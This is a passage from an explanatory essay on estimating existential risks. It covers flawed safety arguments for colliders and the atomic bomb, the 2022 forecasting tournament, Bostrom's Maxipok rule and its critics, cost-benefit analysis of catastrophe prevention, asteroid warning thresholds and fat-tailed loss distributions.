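This is about 100 times the stated risk, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. A stated risk of 10 per cent would stay at almost exactly 10 per cent.

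Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The error may lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth, putting it at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

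Ord and colleagues argue that the same reasoning does not make it wrong to drop a pencil, even though no proof of its safety is infallible. Without a plausible mechanism, keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also admit that their argument may be flawed. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that it is right, the corrected risk in the example above is still about 10⁻⁸, ten times the report's figure.

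The fear that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere is a good case for applying the formula, because the people in charge had to decide how far to trust a calculation. Physicists on the project had correctly worked out that a fusion reaction in air would lose energy faster than it released it, and so die out. But in 1954 designers from the same laboratory, Los Alamos, expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15 because their model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

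Suppose someone in 1945 estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake in the atmosphere calculation, and a 1 in 100 chance of ignition if there was one. The risk of ignition would then have been at least 1 in 100,000, which, with about 2.3 billion people alive, gives an expected toll of at least 23,000 deaths. These inputs are illustrative, and the chance of ignition given a mistake should depend on the calculation's margin of safety. The Castle Bravo prediction was wrong by a factor of two to four, but an error of that size would be harmless in a calculation where air lost energy ten times as fast as it gained it.

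Some people also feared that a particle collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which began operating at Brookhaven in New York State in 2000, might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues note that its argument had around 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere, which is more than a million times the stated risk.

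The case for safety did contain a mistake. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays cause equally violent collisions throughout the universe, yet the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom objected that observers would find their own planet intact even in a universe where such disasters were common. They corrected for this using the Earth's fairly late formation, which would be surprising if planets rarely lasted long. They still concluded that the collider was safe, putting the risk below one in a trillion per year.

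The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider was that it would create a black hole. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that it was safe. Such black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Relying on several such arguments is much safer than relying on one. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in a million, though these three share some physics and so are not fully independent.

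*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that confident in an argument, so the figure can describe only the risk assuming the physics is right. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society accepted up to 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the overall risk had to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had given good grounds for a figure that low.

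But finding a flaw in a safety argument only returns us to the probability of disaster we would have assigned without it, and does not show that the experiment is dangerous. The decision depends on that probability, which is the one term in the formula that physicists cannot calculate. At 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 650 deaths and the collider passes, but at 1 in 100 it is 6,500 and the collider fails.

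### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Researchers have to rely on judgement for such numbers, and they have tried to make the process more systematic. They define the event precisely, ask a panel for private estimates, let the members exchange reasons and revise, and report the median and the spread. The largest such exercise on extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on subjects such as nuclear weapons, AI and disease, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events a year or two ahead.

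Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly and nobody would be left after an extinction to collect a prize. The organisers therefore also paid participants for persuasive explanations and for predicting what the others would say. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' forecasts.

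A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10 per cent of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that the population fell below 5,000. The median forecasts come mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and discussion of it. The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
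|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | – |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | – |

Both groups gave estimates well below Ord's one in six, though his figure also includes catastrophes that people survive. The superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause extinction as an engineered pathogen, whereas Ord thinks engineered pathogens are a much greater danger than nuclear war.

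Months of discussion changed few minds. On AI, the specialists' figure fell from 6 per cent to 3 and the superforecasters' from 0.5 to 0.38, which narrowed the gap but left the specialists' figure about eight times as high. The format may partly explain this. One superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, complained that the debate was spread over 59 questions and that none of the experts he dealt with seemed to know much about machine learning. Other participants described slow exchanges of written comments, and about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

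A better format did not help much. In a later project, 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the organisers, the economist Ezra Karger. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 25 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.1 per cent. By the end they understood each other's arguments but had hardly changed their estimates. Learning the answer to even the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The disagreement was partly about timing, since the worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, to a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years.

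Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have looked for confirmation of what they already thought, since weighing the evidence impartially should have moved them towards each other. This bias would be especially likely when a question is so distant that forecasters will never be confronted with the answer. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, which fits this explanation but would also fit a sincere belief that the danger lies decades away.

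Some of the short-term questions now have answers. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts with outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

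Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. These results don't show whose estimate of extinction risk is better, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The next large set of answers is due in 2030.

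Perhaps the most worrying result was how much the public's estimates depended on the examples people were shown. Members of the public had given medians of 5 per cent for extinction and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. When the organisers asked them again, after showing them the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, the medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million. When the organisers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Some of them probably meant only "very unlikely" and took a number from the list. Experts may be less suggestible, but Karger said in 2024 that nobody had yet run the same test on them.

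### Whether to use numbers at all

Results like these support people who would rather not quantify such risks. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there is no scientific basis for calculating the probability of some things, such as a European war. Cremer and Kemp's complaint that numbers can make personal judgements look objective applies especially to an estimate that changes several hundred thousandfold depending on how someone asks for it. Readers also can't tell from a decimal alone whether it is a limit based on 200,000 years of survival or a median of opinions.

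Karger replied to Rodriguez and Harris that people who make decisions about these dangers already rely on forecasts, and that it is better to state them openly. The asteroid programme described earlier, for example, would spend $30 billion over a century to halve the chance of a billion deaths. A government that turns it down, but will pay $3 million to save a life elsewhere, is acting as if the chance were below 1 in 50,000. It should know if its own advisers think the chance is higher.

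The reply proves less than it may seem to, because the decision implies only that the probability is below a certain level, and only if the government weighs the lives at stake by the probability of losing them. A government that followed maximin would reveal nothing about its beliefs. But those who refuse to quantify still have to decide how much to spend, and leaving their guess unstated makes it no more reliable and harder to criticise.

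Karger advised checking whether a decision changes when one group's forecast replaces the other's. The economist Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, and his results differed greatly depending on which group's forecast he used. But the gap doesn't matter when deciding whether governments should study extinction at all, since 1 per cent and 6 per cent are both alarming. Even these rough numbers give some support to the claim that the main dangers are man-made. A natural risk of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to about 0.09 per cent by 2100, less than a tenth of even the superforecasters' total. The support is weaker on the loosest limit, 1 in 14,000 a year, which comes to nearly 0.6 per cent.

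The forecasts cannot support much finer comparisons. People can calculate very small probabilities when they understand the mechanism, as with lotteries, but no panel has shown that it can tell a one in a billion chance of extinction from a one in a trillion chance. When 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, that difference amounts to almost 100 million expected lives.

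## Expected value and Bostrom's Maxipok rule

Expected lives give a reason to spend money only if the money changes the probability of losing them. As in the asteroid example, the calculation therefore needs the fraction of the risk that the money would remove, which effective altruists call tractability:

lives saved per dollar = (probability of catastrophe × fraction removed × lives at stake) ÷ cost.

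### Four lives per dollar

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, works through an example with inputs that look conservative:

- The risk of extinction over the next century is 1 per cent, the superforecasters' median.
- Biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- Spending $250 billion on biosecurity removes 1 per cent of that: 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵.
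- Each dollar therefore lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.
- If extinction would cost 10¹⁷ lives (ten billion per century for a billion years), each dollar saves 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 10¹⁷ = **4 lives** on average.

The fourth step assumes that every dollar does as much as every other.

For comparison, Tarsney takes a public health programme that saves a life for about $3,500, or 0.0003 lives per dollar. On these figures, biosecurity does 14,000 times as much good per dollar. Someone with $3,500 to give can either save about one life or lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 7 trillion.

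The $3,500 figure is a January 2025 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell for a programme that gives vitamin A to young children. GiveWell (2026) has since concluded that the supplements lower a child's risk of death by 1 to 11 per cent in the settings it modelled, compared with an average of 19 per cent in the trials. Its podcast episode *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs* gives a cost of $1,000 to $8,500 per life saved, depending on the location. Anywhere in that range, biosecurity would still be thousands of times more cost-effective.

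### The input that matters most

Doubling any of the first three inputs doubles the answer, so what matters is how far wrong each could be.

The $250 billion and the 1 per cent cut come from Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They started from a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. They put the cost of doing this for a century at about $250 billion. For extinction, they lowered the assumed reduction in risk from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, because anyone who designed a disease to kill everybody would probably also design it to defeat medical defences. The 1 per cent is therefore a cautious guess that isn't based on any trial.

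The probability of a catastrophe is even less certain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three models, whose estimates for the century ranged from 0.00016 per cent to 2 per cent. The highest came from an informal survey at a conference in Oxford in 2008. The lowest came from the risk of laboratory accidents and misuse, combined with an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance that a resulting pandemic would become an existential catastrophe. Replacing the 0.1 per cent in Tarsney's calculation with these estimates gives between 0.0064 and 80 lives per dollar. His figure may be too high, since the superforecasters' estimate for engineered pathogens was nearer a hundredth of their total than a tenth. But even 0.0064 lives per dollar is $156 per life, far less than $3,500.

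The number of lives at stake matters most because it has the widest plausible range and can reverse the comparison. The table changes only this number and keeps Tarsney's other inputs.

| Assumption about the future | Lives at stake | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 8 × 10⁹ | $3.1 million |
| Extinction risk stays at 1% in every century | 10¹² | $25,000 |
| Sagan's ten million years | 5 × 10¹⁴ | $50 |
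| Ten billion people a century for a billion years | 10¹⁷ | $0.25 |

Public health is more cost-effective in the top two rows, and biosecurity is more cost-effective in the bottom two. They are equally cost-effective at about 7 trillion lives, roughly 900 times the present population. The second row uses Thorstad's model of constant risk, with ten billion lives per century.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's results also depended on the risk estimate when they discounted future benefits by 5 per cent a year, which removes nearly all the value of distant generations. With the survey's probabilities, saving a year of life cost between $1,300 and $52,000, below the $100,000 that rich countries usually consider reasonable for a year of healthy life. With the laboratory model, it cost between $330,000 and $16 million, so ordinary health care was better value for money.

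### Uncertainty over orders of magnitude

One might expect such uncertainty to count against the calculation. Within expected-value reasoning, it often has the opposite effect. Suppose someone's best guess is 10¹⁷ future lives, but they think it could easily be ten times too high or ten times too low, and give equal credence to 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. The expected number of lives is then

(0.5 × 10¹⁶) + (0.5 × 10¹⁸) = 5.05 × 10¹⁷,

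about five times the best guess. The two errors are equal as ratios but not as numbers of lives: the low estimate is 9 × 10¹⁶ below the best guess, and the high one is 9 × 10¹⁷ above it. If the guess could be a thousand times too high or too low, the expected number would be 500 times the best guess. Tarsney concludes that uncertainty of this kind tends to favour long shots over safe bets.

The increase can disappear when two inputs are linked. Suppose that the risk from biotechnology is either 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and that either 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁸ lives are at stake. If these are independent and each value is equally likely, the expected loss is 0.00505 × 5.05 × 10¹⁷, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ lives, more than 25 times the 10¹⁴ that the central estimates give. But a world that is dangerous now may well stay dangerous, and so have a short future. If the higher risk always goes with the smaller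 number of lives, the expected loss is 10¹⁴ in both cases, the same as the central estimates give.

### Whether simple models inflate the stakes

The best guess may be too high. Tarsney accepts that astronomical estimates come naturally from very simple models, in which one event, such as surviving this century, has the same predictable effect on everything for a billion years. Adding detail to the model will usually lower the estimate. In the table, replacing guaranteed survival with a constant risk of 1 per cent lowers the stakes by a factor of 100,000. A closer look also lowered the estimated benefit of vitamin A supplements, though less sharply, even after 11 large trials had tested them.

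He gives the familiar reply that even a small credence in a vast future keeps the expected value high. A credence of 1 per cent in the last row of the table and 99 per cent in the second lowers the cost per life from $25,000 to $25, which is less than the cost per life for vitamin A. With much smaller credences, the reply depends on fanaticism, the thesis that any probability of a benefit, however small, can outweigh a sure benefit if the stakes are high enough.

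Another doubt is whether anyone can tell in advance which projects will have enormous effects. If every project had about the same chance of changing the course of history, those chances would cancel out and only the ordinary benefits would matter. Tarsney finds this implausible, because someone who campaigns for nuclear disarmament seems much more likely than most altruists to save millions of lives. He also points to people who seem to have had such effects, such as Norman Borlaug, whose work on crops, by one estimate, saved more than a billion people from starvation. But Borlaug's success is weak evidence that a donor could have identified him beforehand, as the calculation requires.

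### Maxipok

If 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, almost all the expected value of an altruistic choice comes from its effect on existential risk. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb for such cases, called Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. He said it could not be an absolute principle because there are clearly other moral goals. He wanted it to correct a bias in how people choose good causes. Nobody is suffering yet from a future extinction, so preventing one brings less of the satisfaction that attracts people to what he called "feel-good projects".

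A little algebra gives the conditions under which the shortcut agrees with expected value. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, and D its expected value if humanity does not. The expected value of an option is

PK + (1 − P)D = D + P(K − D).

If K and D are the same for every option, and K is larger than D, then the option with the highest P also has the highest expected value. The sum leaves out the burden an option places on people today, so that burden has to be negligible too.

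Each condition can fail. If only 10¹² lives are at stake, biosecurity does more to prevent extinction, but vitamin A saves more lives per dollar. An action might also make a permanent tyranny less cruel without making it less likely, which raises D but does not change P. Most recent debate is about K.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In January 2026 the research organisation Forethought published a critique of Maxipok by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi. They note that Bostrom sometimes made a stronger claim than his rule of thumb. In *Astronomical Waste* he called reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who maximise expected total well-being. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, reply that people can also improve the futures in which humanity survives. They divide the impact of an action into two parts:

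(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

- x is the action, and b is a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money instead.
- P_x and P_b are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under x and under b.
- K_x and K_b are the expected values of the future under x and under b, if no such catastrophe happens.

The part before the plus sign is the "existential impact", the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The part after it is the "trajectory impact", the gain from making a surviving civilisation better. Their sum, P_xK_x − P_bK_b, is the whole difference in expected value if a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing.

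Their main example concerns a world in which small terrorist groups could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If the future without such a government is worth 100, provided humanity survives, then:

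- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = **1**
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (95 − 100) = **−5**

The world government therefore lowers expected value by 4, from 99 to 95, yet Maxipok favours it because it raises the probability of survival.

The result depends on comparing a permanent loss with one century's benefit. A government that lasted forever would presumably keep preventing attacks. If the danger would otherwise continue at 1 per cent per century, humanity's chance of surviving six centuries would be 0.99⁶, or about 94 per cent. Removing the danger for that long would slightly outweigh the 5 per cent loss, and Maxipok would give the right answer. The example still refutes Maxipok as an exact rule, because the rule would favour the government even if the danger lasted only a year.

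Maxipok would be safe to follow if futures were either very good or nearly worthless, with little in between, and if no action could change that. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy". They quote Bostrom as accepting that the concept of existential risk is less useful if many roughly equally plausible futures vary continuously in value. They think futures do vary this way. For example, a stable dictatorship could be anything from dreadful to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted.

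### Replies on Maxipok's behalf

One reply is that the 5 per cent loss would not last. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best course, much as a planet's gravity captures anything that comes close enough. If the loss is permanent with probability *c* and otherwise fades quickly enough to ignore, the world government's total impact is 1 − 5*c*. The case against the world government therefore succeeds only if *c* is above 20 per cent.

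One argument for expecting convergence is economic. Extra spending on personal comfort eventually makes little difference, whereas moral causes can absorb almost unlimited resources. Very rich descendants with even a weak wish to do good might therefore devote most of their wealth to it. MacAskill and Assadi answer that people can be mistaken about what is good, and might spend the wealth on ever more temples to their god. A dictator could also understand morality and not care, or avoid arguments that might change his mind.

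A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, suggests that people who want to do what is right, but are unsure what that is, should come to agree as they share evidence. Agreement on a moderately mistaken view would be enough for Maxipok, which requires only that futures that avoid catastrophe be similar in value and better than those that don't. But the argument does not apply to people with fixed aims. In the commenter's example, if one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, no amount of shared information will resolve their disagreement.

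Other defenders of Maxipok think that the effects of everything except extinction fade in the long run, whether or not people agree about morality. But then permanent tyranny would also be impossible, so Maxipok would be too broad, and the right rule would be to maximise the probability of survival. MacAskill and Assadi also think some values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to die out. An advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly and check later versions against stored ones. And if a group that settles another star system can defend it against much stronger attackers, the first division of space might never change.

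The commenter doubts that such arrangements would last. Even an AI system with fixed goals would keep learning, and what it learned might change how it understood those goals. Occasional random behaviour could also let a society escape. With a 1 per cent chance of escape per century, an arrangement would last about 100 centuries on average, out of the ten million for which the Earth may stay habitable. A trajectory change therefore has to be almost impossible to reverse to matter as much as extinction. Nobody has built an institution anywhere near that durable, but the technology that MacAskill and Assadi have in mind does not exist yet.

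Another defence of Maxipok is that value may have an upper limit, and that a free and happy civilisation of 100 billion people would already be close to it. Most surviving futures would then be nearly as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that misery does not seem to have a matching limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If a good future in one of them is near the upper limit, even a 1 in 10²² chance of filling them all with suffering could make humanity's survival bad on average, which would undermine Maxipok.

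The other possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than the likely alternatives, so any future that falls well short of the best is nearly worthless. The evidence for this is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, far less than a factor of a thousand. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided, but argue that different groups may divide the resources. If half went to the best use, the future would have about half its possible value, and raising that share from 50 to 51 per cent would be worth about as much as removing a 2 per cent risk of extinction.

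The same commenter points out that division could instead support Maxipok. If thousands of groups each made their own choices, the good and bad results would average out, and every surviving future would have a similar total value. This works only if the groups' choices are largely independent. A rule adopted before the division, such as one about slavery, might shift all their choices at once.

Cotton-Barratt, who had helped define existential catastrophe as a large loss of expected value, objected that MacAskill and Assadi had picked the wrong target, because a rule of thumb cannot be true or false. He argued that it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow. He also finds a weaker version of Dichotomy plausible, in which most permanent changes for the worse would leave the future with less than a tenth of its value. Those changes would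 then count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them.

MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. The risk from biotechnology in Tarsney's example would just qualify, and so might the founding of a world government. Cotton-Barratt replies that they have not shown that people who follow this advice would do better than people who follow Maxipok. His objection is fair because a trajectory impact is usually harder to estimate than a change in the risk of extinction, and people with different values will disagree even about whether it is positive.

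Another comment on *Against Maxipok* gives a political reason to keep Maxipok, the simpler rule. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. Maxipok loses this advantage in a case like the world government, where the three countries would have to agree on how to rule the world in order to make it safer.

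## Cost–benefit analysis and heavy-tailed losses

Governments already have a way to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths: they put a price on small reductions in the risk of dying and compare the total benefit with the cost. The price is based on what living people would pay for their own safety, so the method doesn't require a view on how much distant generations matter.

### The value of a statistical life

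If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would pay for slightly more safety, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, while American agencies mainly infer the value from behaviour, such as spending on smoke alarms or the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies also discount later benefits.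 At 7 per cent a year, the higher of the two standard American rates, a life saved in ten years counts for about half as much as a life saved now.

The American judge Richard Posner extended cost–benefit analysis to extinction in *Catastrophe* (2004), a book about disasters with a very low and often unknown probability, including asteroid impacts, pandemics and accidents in particle accelerators. As with a crash barrier, the expected loss is the probability of the disaster times the number of deaths times the value of each life. Posner also divided what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives the probability at which the spending breaks even. The deaths of all 330 million Americans, at $11.8 million each, would be a loss of $3.9 quadrillion. NASA's planetary defence budget of $304.2 million would therefore break even if it removed a yearly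 risk of about 1 in 13 million.

The $3.9 quadrillion figure is over a hundred times what the United States produces in a year, so no country could pay it. It makes sense only when multiplied by a small probability, because it is derived from what people pay for small changes in risk.

### Asteroids, where the frequencies are known

An asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 150 million years. If the next one would kill all eight billion people, the expected toll is

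8,000,000,000 ÷ 150,000,000 ≈ 53 deaths a year.

About 41,000 people die on American roads each year, while about two of the 53 expected asteroid deaths a year would be American. Preventing those two deaths would be worth $26 million a year, less than a tenth of NASA's planetary defence budget. But that budget also pays for protection against smaller asteroids, which matter more because they hit more often. If a kilometre-wide asteroid hits once every 500,000 years and kills a billion people each time, as in the first example of asteroid defence, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year, before accounting for the impacts that telescopes have ruled out.

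These figures include only people now alive. If extinction would also prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, the expected loss from planet-killers rises from 53 lives a year to about 670 million. Whether to count future lives therefore affects the estimate far more than any remaining uncertainty in the astronomy.

Planetary defence agencies use scales and thresholds rather than doing such sums for each case. The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* explains that the Torino scale combines the chance of a collision with the damage it would do, and runs from 0 for no chance of impact to 10 for certain impact and probable worldwide devastation. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a formal notice when the chance of impact passes 1 per cent. Its threshold for planning on the ground is 10 per cent, according to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*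 (2025). Xataka On reported that a second international group, which plans space missions, responds to asteroids larger than 50 metres with more than a 1 per cent chance of impact within 50 years.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first to set off a formal notice. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, and within about a month its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 per cent. It reached level 3 on the Torino scale, and the chance of impact peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February 2025, according to Live Science's *'Potentially hazardous' asteroid 2024 YR4 was Earth's first real-life planetary defense test*. Six days later, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004 per cent. Its remaining chance of hitting the Moon fell to zero in March 2026, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026).

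One should expect the estimated chance of impact to rise and then collapse as observations improve. If early measurements leave a strip of possible positions 100 times as wide as the Earth, with the Earth inside it, the chance of impact is roughly 1 per cent. If better measurements narrow the strip to 32 Earth widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. Further narrowing usually leaves the Earth outside the strip, and the chance collapses.

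A fixed threshold of 1 per cent would be a poor guide to spending, because it would ignore a smaller chance of a much larger disaster. It is more defensible as a trigger for notices, because a few more weeks of observation take little effort and usually settle whether the asteroid will hit. The Torino scale does take size into account. The larger asteroid Apophis, for example, reached level 4 in 2004.

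### The case for spending more without counting the future

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the same method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, for which nobody has frequency data. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and ask whether the American government should pay for a ten-year programme to make one less likely. The programme would include prototype vaccines, a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety.

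- **Risk:** Ord's estimates for the century are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together they give about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade.
- **Effect:** The programme costs less than $400 billion and lowers the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- **Lives:** A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of a world population of up to nine billion. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.
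- **Value:** At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent for ten years leaves **$646 billion**.

About 80 per cent of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the programme passes a cost–benefit test even if benefits to everyone else are ignored. The estimate also uses deliberately cautious inputs. The benefit rises to $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost, with a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points (which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate), a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

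The weakest input is the effect of the programme. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a large set of imagined worlds that fit present evidence, the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000. This is a judgement, unsupported by any trial or record. On the cautious values, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.062 percentage points, which is about a thirtieth of the total if Ord's estimates are right. If the true risk is a tenth as large, the programme has to remove a third of it, which is much harder to believe. Judging by the superforecasters' figures, the risk may well be lower than Ord estimates. They gave a 9 per cent chance by 2100 to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, so the chance they give to five billion deaths must be lower still.

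The total may also include spending that is not worth its cost. About 94 per cent of the itemised spending goes on pandemics, while AI, which accounts for more than half of the estimated risk, gets at most $10 billion. The benefits of the cheaper parts could make up for pandemic spending that would not be justified on its own. Shulman and Thornley avoid this problem with a separate argument for the pandemic spending. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and assume such pandemics happen about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. This is the most secure part of their case because it relies on a disaster that has happened.

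The value of a statistical life is estimated from everyday risks and may not apply to the end of civilisation, but the extrapolation is modest as long as the change in each person's risk is small, however large the disaster. The programme changes each American's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000, only a few times the change that researchers usually ask about, and costs each of them about $1,200 over the decade.

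Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out distant generations. They think counting those generations fully would require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, with governments raising taxes and cutting medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and that no democracy would keep such a policy. They also expect that policy to reduce existential risk only slightly more than ordinary cost–benefit analysis would, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. If the risk is 1 per cent and safer research and pathogen monitoring would each halve whatever risk remains, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter.

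Some measures, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund these according to how much citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. Persuasion could change how much people are willing to pay. In a survey they cite, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, as Parfit did. This rose to 50 per cent when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

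One can object that this proposal treats a moral claim as a consumer preference. If Parfit was right, extinction would be just as bad even if few people in a country had thought about it. The proposal better explains what a democratic government may do than how much extinction matters.

### When an average is infinite

All these calculations assume that the expected loss is a finite number. It may not be if extreme losses become rarer too slowly as they grow. Probability distributions of this kind have heavy tails, which economists usually call "fat". The standard example is the Pareto distribution. In the version used by Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, the probability that a loss is at least *x* is

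(1 + *x*)^(−α),

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. The average loss is the area under this curve. It equals 1/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and is infinite otherwise.

We can see why by dividing the area into stretches, each ending where 1 + *x* has doubled. If α is 2, the stretches contribute 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1. If α is 1, each doubling of 1 + *x* halves the probability of a larger loss, so every stretch contributes the same 0.69 and the sum grows without limit, as in the St Petersburg game. If α is 0.5, each stretch contributes more than the one before. When α is 1 or less, past losses are a poor guide because their average never settles and jumps whenever a new largest loss occurs.

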